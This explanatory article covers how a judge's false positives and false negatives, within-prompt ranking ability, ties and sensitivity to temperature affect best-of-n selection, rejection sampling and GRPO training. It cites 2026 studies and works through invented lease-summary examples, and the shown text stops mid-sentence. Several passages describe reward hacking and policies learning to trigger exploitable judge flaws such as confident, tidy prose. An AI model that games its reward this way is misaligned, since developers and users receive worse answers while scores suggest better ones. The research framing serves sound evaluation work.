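# How the reliability of a judge shapes best-of-n selection, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

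## What does a judge do when it selects or scores a model's own samples?

A large language model produces text by sampling, so the same prompt can give different answers of varying quality. Developers draw several answers to one prompt, have a model assess them, and then either keep the best answer or train the language model to produce more like it. The language model that produces the samples is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model that assesses them is called the *judge*. A judge can be a reward model (a network that outputs a score), a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt, or a verifier built only to accept or reject answers.

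Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or run code against tests. A judge is needed for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether medical advice is clear or a short story is any good. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a reasoning model using fixed rules to reward mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. The laboratory's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps this division, but the policy itself judges the hard-to-check tasks. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, also uses programmatic checks wherever they exist and reserves language-model judges for open-ended qualities.

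The section of *DeepSeek-R1* on reward models is titled "Model-based Rewards". Throughout this subject, "model-based" means that a model supplies the reward. The older reinforcement learning literature uses the term for a different topic, in which an agent plans with a learned model of its environment.

The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traces to work by Christiano and others in 2017. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human comparisons of harmfulness with comparisons by a language model that followed about ten written principles, and called the result reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It also observed that the human version was already partly automated, because a preference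 model, not a person, scores each sample.

### Four ways of judging

With a *pointwise score*, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges give a whole number from 0 to 9. To get finer distinctions during training, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

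In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues mostly avoided the format in training because of the computation it requires. The order in which the answers appear can also affect the judge's choice. When DeepSeek-AI collected comparisons for its helpfulness reward model, it queried the comparing model four times per pair with the order randomised, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Pairwise comparisons often serve as training data for a judge that scores answers one at a time.

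An *accept-or-reject* verdict carries a single bit. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual way to turn the marks into a reward:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last gets a reward of 0.7. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer with that fault loses reward.

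### Eight samples and two errors

Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease, and the policy produces eight. A summary is good if it states the tenant's obligations correctly. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 10 and accepts those that score 6 or more. All the numbers are invented.

| Sample | True quality | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 8 | accept |
| B | good | 7 | accept |
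| C | good | 6 | accept |
| D | good | 4 | reject (false negative) |
| E | bad | 9 | accept (false positive) |
| F | bad | 5 | reject |
| G | bad | 3 | reject |
| H | bad | 2 | reject |

Summary D is correct but terse. Summary E is fluent and well organised, and gives the wrong notice period.

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good samples that the judge accepts, here 3 of 4. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad samples that it accepts, here 1 of 4. The *false-negative rate* is the share of good samples that it rejects, or 1 − TPR. The difference TPR − FPR is called Youden's index, or J, and is 0.5 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss.

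Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the samples' true quality. In experiments, researchers estimate it with a *reference reward*, a more trusted measure that they use to check results and keep out of training. The *training reward* is the score that selection or training maximises. Liu and colleagues used a larger language model as their reference, while Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three. Either reference can be wrong. The rates also depend on what the designer means by "good". Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a correct final answer with flawed reasoning is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, and a true positive otherwise.

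### Best-of-n

The simplest procedure draws n samples y₁ to yₙ for a prompt x, scores each one, and returns the sample with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. *WebGPT* (2021), an early system that answered questions using a web browser, selected answers this way with a reward model. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same policy 68% of the time. *WebGPT* calls the method "rejection sampling (best-of-n)", but "rejection sampling" now more often refers to a way of making training data.

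In the lease example, best-of-8 returns summary E, so the tenant reads the wrong notice period. The false positive ruined this answer only because E had the highest score in the group. If the judge had given E a 7, E would still have counted as a false positive, but the tenant would have received summary A. The false negative had no effect on the result, because E would have won even if the judge had scored D fairly.

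If the judge had returned only accept or reject, four summaries would have tied as accepted, and a random pick among them would have a three in four chance of being good, compared with one in two for a random pick from all the summaries. Correcting the false negative alone would raise the chance to four in five, while correcting the false positive alone would guarantee a good pick. When selecting a single answer, wrongly accepted samples therefore matter more than wrongly rejected ones, as long as at least one good sample is accepted.

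### Rejection sampling and fine-tuning

In rejection sampling, the judge's verdicts determine which samples the policy learns from. The developer draws several samples for each of many prompts, keeps those the judge accepts, and fine-tunes a model on them as if an expert had written them. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the kept samples, given the words before it.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. Its developers drew four samples per query from a policy that had already been through one round of reinforcement learning. A language-model critic scored each chain of reasoning for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and the developers discarded the weak ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest, starting from the pre-training checkpoint, so the critic's errors affect a model that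 did not generate the samples.

Of the eight lease summaries, A, B, C and E enter the training set. A quarter of the set is bad, compared with half of the original samples, so the judge has improved the data even though it accepted E, a false positive. But training on E will make the model somewhat more likely to write fluent summaries with a wrong notice period. The set also lacks one good example, D, which was a false negative. Training does not push the model away from writing like D, because rejected samples are left out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the method in general reinforces all accepted answers equally and does not penalise rejected ones.

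Losing D does no harm if the model can learn the same things from the other accepted samples. But if the judge rejects terse summaries on every prompt, the training set is skewed towards long ones.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of the recent experiments use. GRPO repeats a loop, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks into four steps.

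1. Draw a group of G samples for one prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the judge (or a program) give each sample a reward rᵢ.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. Change the policy's parameters so that samples with a positive advantage become more likely and samples with a negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage of sample i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

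and the core of the update, leaving out some safeguards, is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, η is the step size, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy produces sample yᵢ in response to prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make yᵢ more likely. The advantage sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Every word of a sample gets the same advantage, so a summary with one wrong sentence becomes more or less likely as a whole. The safeguards limit how much a single step can change a sample's probability and, optionally, penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point. They do not check whether the reward was right. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that existing methods of this kind fully trust the reward signal.

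If the judge's accept counts as reward 1 and its reject as reward 0, four of the eight rewards in the lease example are 1, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A, B, C and E get an advantage of +1, and D, F, G and H get −1. With a perfect judge, D would have had +1 and E −1, so each error reverses the direction of an update. The policy becomes more likely to produce E and less likely to produce D, a correct summary that rejection sampling would only have left out.

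Using the raw scores as rewards makes the false positive worse. The mean score is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so E gets an advantage of +1.53, the largest in the group, and training reinforces it most strongly. A, the good summary the judge scored highest, gets +1.09.

Because each sample is compared with the rest of its group, the effect of an error depends on the group's other scores. If all eight summaries of a harder lease are bad, a perfect judge gives eight zeros, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If a judge wrongly accepts one, that sample gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A lone false positive on a hard prompt therefore gets a larger push than any good sample in the original group did.

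Zhang and colleagues illustrate ties with a group of eight samples, in which six have reward 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied. The advantages work out to about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the sample with 0.6, and −2.56 for the last. Training can therefore make a sample with reward 0.6 less likely if most of the other samples in its group scored higher.

After the update, the changed policy generates new samples and the loop repeats. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 such steps with eight samples per prompt. If summaries like E have become more common, the judge has more chances to reward them in the next round. A single round of rejection sampling has no such feedback, because all its samples come from the starting policy.

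### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Whether the effects of wrong verdicts cancel out over many rounds depends on where the errors come from. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Errors are *random* if all samples of the same true quality have the same chance of a wrong verdict, and *systematic* if that chance also depends on the prompt or on anything else about the sample.

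Suppose E's acceptance was random, and the judge accepts any bad summary one time in four. Over many groups like this one, a fluent summary with a wrong notice period would get +1 about a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average advantage of about −0.5. Training would still discourage such summaries, but half as strongly as with a perfect judge. The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates would stay the same throughout training, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

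Now suppose the judge accepts any summary with confident prose and tidy headings, whatever the content. Summaries like E then always get a positive advantage, so averaging doesn't correct the error. As the policy writes more of them, the false-positive rate rises above the 1 in 4 measured at the start.

A judge can also systematically reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, report a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then declined 98% of new questions of that type. It still knew most of the capitals, because it answered 94% of the questions correctly when it could not reply "I don't know".

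Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Confident prose with headings is such a trigger, since the policy already wrote it in one sample out of eight. A judge might also accept any text that contains some odd string of symbols, but if the policy never produces that string, no sample earns a reward for it and the flaw doesn't affect training. Whether a flaw in a judge is exploitable therefore depends on the policy being trained.

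Running the judge twice on the same sample captures only part of its random error. *Thomson* measures how much a judge's score varies across repeated runs and compares this with the differences between samples, on the reasoning that such variation adds noise to the update without moving it in a useful direction. A judge whose scores don't vary at all between runs would pass this test, but it could still give summary E a 9 every time.

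### Measuring with a judge and optimising against it

A judge can be adequate for measuring a policy but poor for improving it. In the example, the judge estimates that 4 out of the 8 summaries are good, which is the correct share because its two errors cancel.

The errors will not always cancel so neatly. If they are random, the expected share of accepted samples is FPR + J × (true share of good samples), which follows from Gupta and Joshi's error model. With the rates above, a policy whose summaries are good 80% of the time would have an expected acceptance rate of 65%. This understates the true share, but it is still higher for a better policy, and anyone who knows the two error rates can estimate the true share from it. More samples make that estimate more precise.

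A larger sample would have steadied the measurement, but in selection it makes the developer more likely to end up with E, the judge's worst mistake. If the developer draws one of the eight summaries at random, the chance of getting E is 1 in 8. If the developer draws four and keeps the highest-scoring, the chance is 1 in 2, since E wins whenever it is present. With all eight, it is certain. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same warning about best-of-n in general. However, a larger n also raises the chance that a truly strong answer is among the candidates, and which effect is larger depends on the judge.

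Unlike selection from a fixed pool, reinforcement learning changes the answers that the policy writes, so a judge's accuracy on old answers may not hold for new ones. Liu and colleagues found that training with judges that had similar agreement scores on a fixed test set produced very different policies. When DeepSeek-AI trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. The last stage of training *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400.

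## Which kind of reliability does selection need?

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with more trusted ones over many prompts and reporting a single figure, such as a correlation. A high figure can mean that the judge can identify which prompts the policy answered well, or which of several answers to one prompt is best. Best-of-n depends only on how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt.

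Suppose the policy writes two summaries of a short lease and two of a long one, with these invented scores:

| Summary | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Short lease, A | 9 | 8 |
| Short lease, B | 8 | 9 |
| Long lease, A | 3 | 2 |
| Long lease, B | 2 | 3 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.95, yet the judge picks the worse summary both times. The correlation is high because the judge scored the short lease's summaries well above the long lease's. That difference helps a developer see where the policy struggles, but someone who needs a summary of the long lease has to choose between summaries of that lease.

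### Prompt means and deviations

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting each score into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the sample. For sample i of prompt x, the judge's score S and the reference score O are

Sₓᵢ = μₓ(S) + εₓᵢ(S)

Oₓᵢ = μₓ(O) + εₓᵢ(O)

Here μ is the mean over all the samples for that prompt, and ε is how far this sample lies above or below it. All samples of a prompt share the same μ, so it doesn't affect which one has the highest score. The *global correlation*, taken over all samples of all prompts, mixes agreement on μ with agreement on ε. The *within-prompt correlation* measures only agreement on ε, and is −1 in the lease example.

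The prompt mean also cancels out in reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages, because the group's mean reward is subtracted from each sample's reward. In rejection sampling with a fixed threshold, however, the mean affects which prompts the policy trains on. If samples need a score of 6 or more, a judge that scores one prompt generously and another harshly can accept every sample for the first and none for the second.

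Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's quality score served as the reference.

The global correlation was 0.47. Landesberg says teams often assume that a judge with a correlation at this level is safe to optimise against. The within-prompt correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

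The cost of a wrong pick depends on how far apart the answers are, so Landesberg also reports *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74 and a perfect pick gets 0.90. A judge whose picks averaged 0.82 would therefore have a recovery of about 50%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, so GPT-5 missed about four fifths of the possible gain.

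Landesberg's variance figures make it possible to work out how little the ranking of answers contributed to the global correlation. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The global correlation is then

r(global) = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r(between) + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r(within)

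where r(between) is the correlation between the two sets of prompt means. The within-prompt term comes to 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06 of the total of 0.47. If everything else stayed the same, a judge that ranked answers at random would still have a global correlation of 0.41, and a judge with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and four of them had a higher recovery than GPT-5 did in the main test:

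| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the global one for every judge. However, ranking the five judges by global correlation gives the correct order of recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A global figure can therefore help a developer choose between judges tested on the same samples, but it is a poor guide to how good the selected responses will be. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain from four candidates requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters requires about 0.76.

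It is also easy to raise the global correlation without making the judge pick better answers. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores to fit the reference better, while keeping their order, the global correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery barely changed. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. Recovery also rose, from 21.0% to 67.2%, because GPT-5 almost always scored the unhelpful answer lower. But GPT-5 got no better at telling the other four answers apart, so even recovery is informative only if the test candidates resemble those the judge will score in use.

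The main test falls short of that standard because its candidates came from different models and system prompts, while best-of-n normally draws all its samples from one policy. Landesberg also ran a pilot with four samples per prompt from Llama-3.3-70B alone, judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. That looks much worse than the main result, but the pilot had only 24 prompts, too few to estimate recovery precisely. Landesberg trained no models, so any consequence for reinforcement learning is an inference from how the advantages work.

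### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about 67% of the time. For 99% of the prompts in a sample of 500, two or more answers tied for the top score, so the final choice among them was usually random.

A tie can mean that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or that scoring them separately is too coarse to show a difference it could detect. To find out which, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored the same. The absolute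 figures somewhat overstate its performance, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

The advantage of pairwise judging did not hold reliably with four candidates. In two small trials, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair among four answers, and recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A larger exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts found higher recovery with pairwise judging (51.3%) than with scores (20.7%), but hardly any of those prompts had a full set of comparisons. GPT-5's 79.8% in the small trial is also far above the 21.0% in the main test, so the small trials are weak evidence about the size of any effect.

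Breaking ties helps little if the judge has no further information to break them with. Averaging five separate scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Choosing between nearly equal samples

Fine-grained judgement, which means choosing between samples of almost equal quality, is harder than spotting a bad answer. In Landesberg's pairwise test, GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small gap in reference quality and 94.1% of pairs with a large gap.

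If two answers differ in quality by g and a judge picks the better one with probability p, its choice is on average (p − ½)g better than a random pick. A perfect judge's choice is ½g better. The judge therefore recovers a fraction 2p − 1 of the perfect judge's gain, or about 33% on the small gaps and 88% on the large ones.

A mistake on a small gap loses little quality, so a judge that fails only on close calls is good enough if the other gaps are large. If nearly all the gaps are small, close calls account for nearly all the possible gain from selection, and selection with the judge achieves only a third of that gain.

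Samples from one policy tend to produce this situation because they come from the same parameters, and so share the same knowledge and habits of style. A policy that hasn't learned how notice periods work, for example, will probably get them wrong in most of its eight summaries. The remaining differences come from the randomness of sampling. Drawing more samples usually narrows the gap between the best and second-best, because more of them fall near the top.

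Questions with a right or wrong answer are an exception, because one policy can answer the same question correctly in one sample and incorrectly in another. On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, Landesberg found that 70% of the variance in correctness lay within prompts, compared with 19% of the variance in quality in the main test. Recovery was still only 30%, so the larger variance within prompts was not enough to make the judge good at selection.

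### More candidates and harder questions

Judging a single pair correctly is also easier than finding the best of a larger group. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* with judges of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. The team took records of agents' work, had a language model insert one specific flaw into each, such as an invented citation, and had people check the edits. A judge passes if it scores the original strictly higher than the flawed version.

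The best of 14 judges passed 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning flaw, 54.5% with a tool-use flaw and 47.5% with a flaw in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a pass rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge did worse than chance. One open model, Qwen3-32B, passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which suggests it gave both versions the same score most of the time. Asking the judge to score only the altered step, with the earlier steps as context, raised the pass rate on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outside a benchmark, a developer doesn't know in advance which step contains the flaw and would have to pay for the judge to score every step.

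Accuracy fell when the original had to outscore between four and seven flawed versions at once. It fell most for the long records of agents' steps and less for the final reports. Some fall is inevitable, because the judge chooses wrongly if even one flawed version outscores the original. A judge that got each pair right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the original over five flawed versions 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Real errors are correlated because every comparison uses the original's score, so the fall should be smaller than that.

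Judges also rank answers less accurately on questions that the policy finds hard. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer 15,336 difficult questions many times each, then rank its explanations without seeing which answers were correct. They measured how often a correct candidate ranked above an incorrect one, which would be 50% with random guessing. The figure was below 50% where correct candidates were scarcest. It rose steeply as they became more common, and half of its total rise above 50% had occurred by the point where 14.7% of the candidates were correct.

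The number of wrong answers shown to the judge does not fully explain this pattern, which remained when Ji and colleagues showed the judge exactly two correct and six incorrect candidates for every question. The pattern also remained when another model, Mimo v2.5, judged DeepSeek's answers. When the policy rarely gets a question right, its wrong explanations seem to be hard to distinguish from right ones.

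Changing the model that wrote the answers had a larger effect. On average, DeepSeek ranked correct candidates above incorrect ones 85% of the time, whether Mimo wrote the answers with its reasoning mode on or off. But when Mimo's reasoning was on, DeepSeek's ranking was much worse on hard questions than on easy ones, while with it off, the ranking hardly varied with difficulty.

Another experiment hints at how the wrong explanations get chosen. Among 713 groups in which correct candidates were a minority, DeepSeek ranked a correct candidate higher 68.4% of the time. Swapping the explanations between answers lowered this to 48.2%. The judge apparently relied on whether an explanation supported its answer, and a coherent argument can support a wrong answer too.

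Selection could help most on hard questions, where a single sample is usually wrong but the batch may still contain a correct one. On questions where correct candidates were present but made up less than an eighth of the total, the judge's top choice out of eight was right 6.0 percentage points more often than the most common answer. Over all questions, the judge's top choice was right 69.0% of the time, the most common answer 63.8%, and a random candidate 42.5%.

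### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's majority verdict, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15.

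The pairs were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a typical evaluation would probably show fewer flips. But they reasonably represent samples from one policy. Scoring each answer separately was no more consistent. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so one score per answer is not enough to rank answers that close.

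Asking a judge the same question repeatedly shows which verdict it tends to give. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and a majority of 11 matched it in 95%. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so the majority could be wrong. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers, so some changes of verdict may come from a preference for one position rather than from chance.

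Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. They imagine two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random, however its instructions are worded. The other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the rest. Repeating the same call reveals the first judge's randomness, but the second judge looks perfectly consistent until someone rewords the instructions.

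To measure this, they cross many wordings with both orders of the answers and repeat each combination. The chance that two verdicts disagree then splits into four parts:

total disagreement = wording + order + interaction of wording and order + call

The total is the chance that two verdicts disagree when each uses a randomly chosen wording and order. The call part is the chance that they disagree when both use the same wording and order. The other parts measure how much the mix of verdicts shifts with the wording, the order, or the combination of the two.

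Lowering a judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is, can make its verdicts more consistent across repeated calls but more sensitive to wording and order. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the call part fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054 and the order part rose from 0.055 to 0.178. A slight preference can become absolute, because a wording that leads the judge to choose A 60% of the time at temperature 1 can lead it to choose A every time at temperature 0. Gemma4-31B showed a similar but smaller rise in the wording part, and both rises appeared again on 320 new items.

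Yagubyan also found that lower temperature made verdicts more repeatable, reducing the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In a separate test at a fixed temperature, a rewording with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

A more repeatable judge is more useful only if it tends to prefer the better answer. Feng and colleagues based each decision on four Qwen calls, using two prompt wordings, each with the answers in both orders. At temperature 0, the share of decisions that ended in a 2–2 tie rose from 19% to 39%. Across five collections of such decisions, 905 of the 929 ties arose because all four calls chose whichever answer came first, so those calls were consistent but gave no information about which answer was better.

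The effect of lower temperature on accuracy depended on how ties were counted. When a tie counted as no decision, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, with a wide margin of error that included zero. When a coin toss settled ties, accuracy rose by 2.9 points across 240 pooled items. In training, variation between identical calls would act like random error, while a fixed preference would act like systematic error.

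### Judging research proposals

Judges' accuracy is closest to chance on tasks where even experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, so the researcher who set each label saw a large gap between the proposals.

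Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the models tested. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none of them was clearly distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect a score near 100%. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers had agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

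Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, getting 69% right. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. This is worrying because selection always involves same-prompt comparisons, although 18 pairs are very few. A likely cause is that models paid too much attention to how closely a proposal answered its prompt, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. In ordinary best-of-n, answering the prompt is usually part of what makes an answer good, so the same tendency would do less harm. Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

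More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance at judging the proposals, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

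## How much of the best-of-n gain survives an unreliable judge?

Drawing more samples raises the *coverage*, the chance that at least one of them is good. The user receives only one answer, so the gain also depends on whether the selection step finds a good one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct made thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems and produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them. Choosing the model's most common answer solved only about 43% of the problems, and more attempts barely changed that.

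### The ceiling for accept-or-reject judges

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each of n samples, and the developer returns one of the accepted samples at random. If the judge accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. Let p be the policy's solve rate on this prompt, meaning the chance that a single sample is good. The chance that a sample is both good and accepted is

a = TPR × p

and the chance that a sample is accepted at all is

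s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

The judge accepts at least one of the n samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An accepted sample is good with probability a/s, and picking one at random doesn't change that. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Iyengar proves that this formula is exact if the samples for a prompt are independent. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the judge's *precision* on that prompt, because more samples raise the chance that the judge accepts one but don't make an accepted sample more likely to be correct.

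A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would count as a good one. On a prompt with a solve rate of 0.2, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26, so the ceiling is about 69%. The table shows the same judge on an easier prompt and a much harder one.

| Solve rate | Coverage with 16 samples | Success with 16 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 97% | 69% | 69% |
| 2% | 28% | 13% | 16% |

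With 100 samples, coverage on the hardest prompt would rise to 87%, while success would stay at 16%.

The reason is easiest to see in odds. Among accepted samples,

odds of being good = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

This judge therefore multiplies the odds by 9. At a solve rate of 20%, it turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4. At 2%, it turns 1 to 49 into 9 to 49, so most accepted samples are still bad. The judge is equally accurate on both prompts, but the harder one produces 49 bad samples for every good one, which gives it more chances to accept a bad sample.

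Most of the possible improvement also comes from reducing false positives. On the hardest prompt, raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 would lift the ceiling only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the FPR from 0.1 to 0.01 would lift it to 65%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the remaining shortfall using J, the difference between the two rates. If the developer keeps drawing until the judge accepts a sample, and nothing limits how far selection can move from the policy's usual answers, their result can be rearranged to give

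recovery = p × J / s

The example judge has a J of 0.8 at every solve rate, but its recovery is 80% at a solve rate of 50%, 62% at 20% and 14% at 2%. A single J measured over a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to recovery on the prompts where selection could help most.

False negatives mostly increase the number of samples needed. If the judge accepts a sample with probability s, the first acceptance takes 1/s draws on average, which is about 4 at a solve rate of 20% and 9 at 2%. Rejecting more good samples raises this number, which is a serious problem only when few draws are available. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's attempts to fix real software bugs, with a language model estimating whether each fix was correct. With one attempt per bug, discarding fixes rated below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there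 was no second attempt to replace them.

Real judges can be much worse than the example. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A single verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.8. If those rates held at a solve rate of 20%, the ceiling would be about 31%.

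They probably would not hold exactly, because a judge's error rates vary with the prompt. In the bug-fixing data, the judge was more lenient on easy bugs. When Iyengar let the rates differ between bugs, the average error in forecasting success beyond a small pilot fell from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

### Why a few samples can be better than many

On a single prompt, the value of the success formula never falls as n grows, but the formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined the case where a wrong answer does harm, as when a bug reaches users. Their judge was a small set of unit tests from the programming benchmark HumanEval, and a much larger set served as the reference. A program that passed the small set but failed the larger one was a false positive.

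They gave a correct program a value of 1, a false positive a negative value, and no program a value of 0. When a false positive had a value of −4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves. When the penalty for a false positive was high enough, the best number was zero.

This is odd at first, since each attempt is independent of the last. On any one prompt, a false positive with cost c makes the expected value

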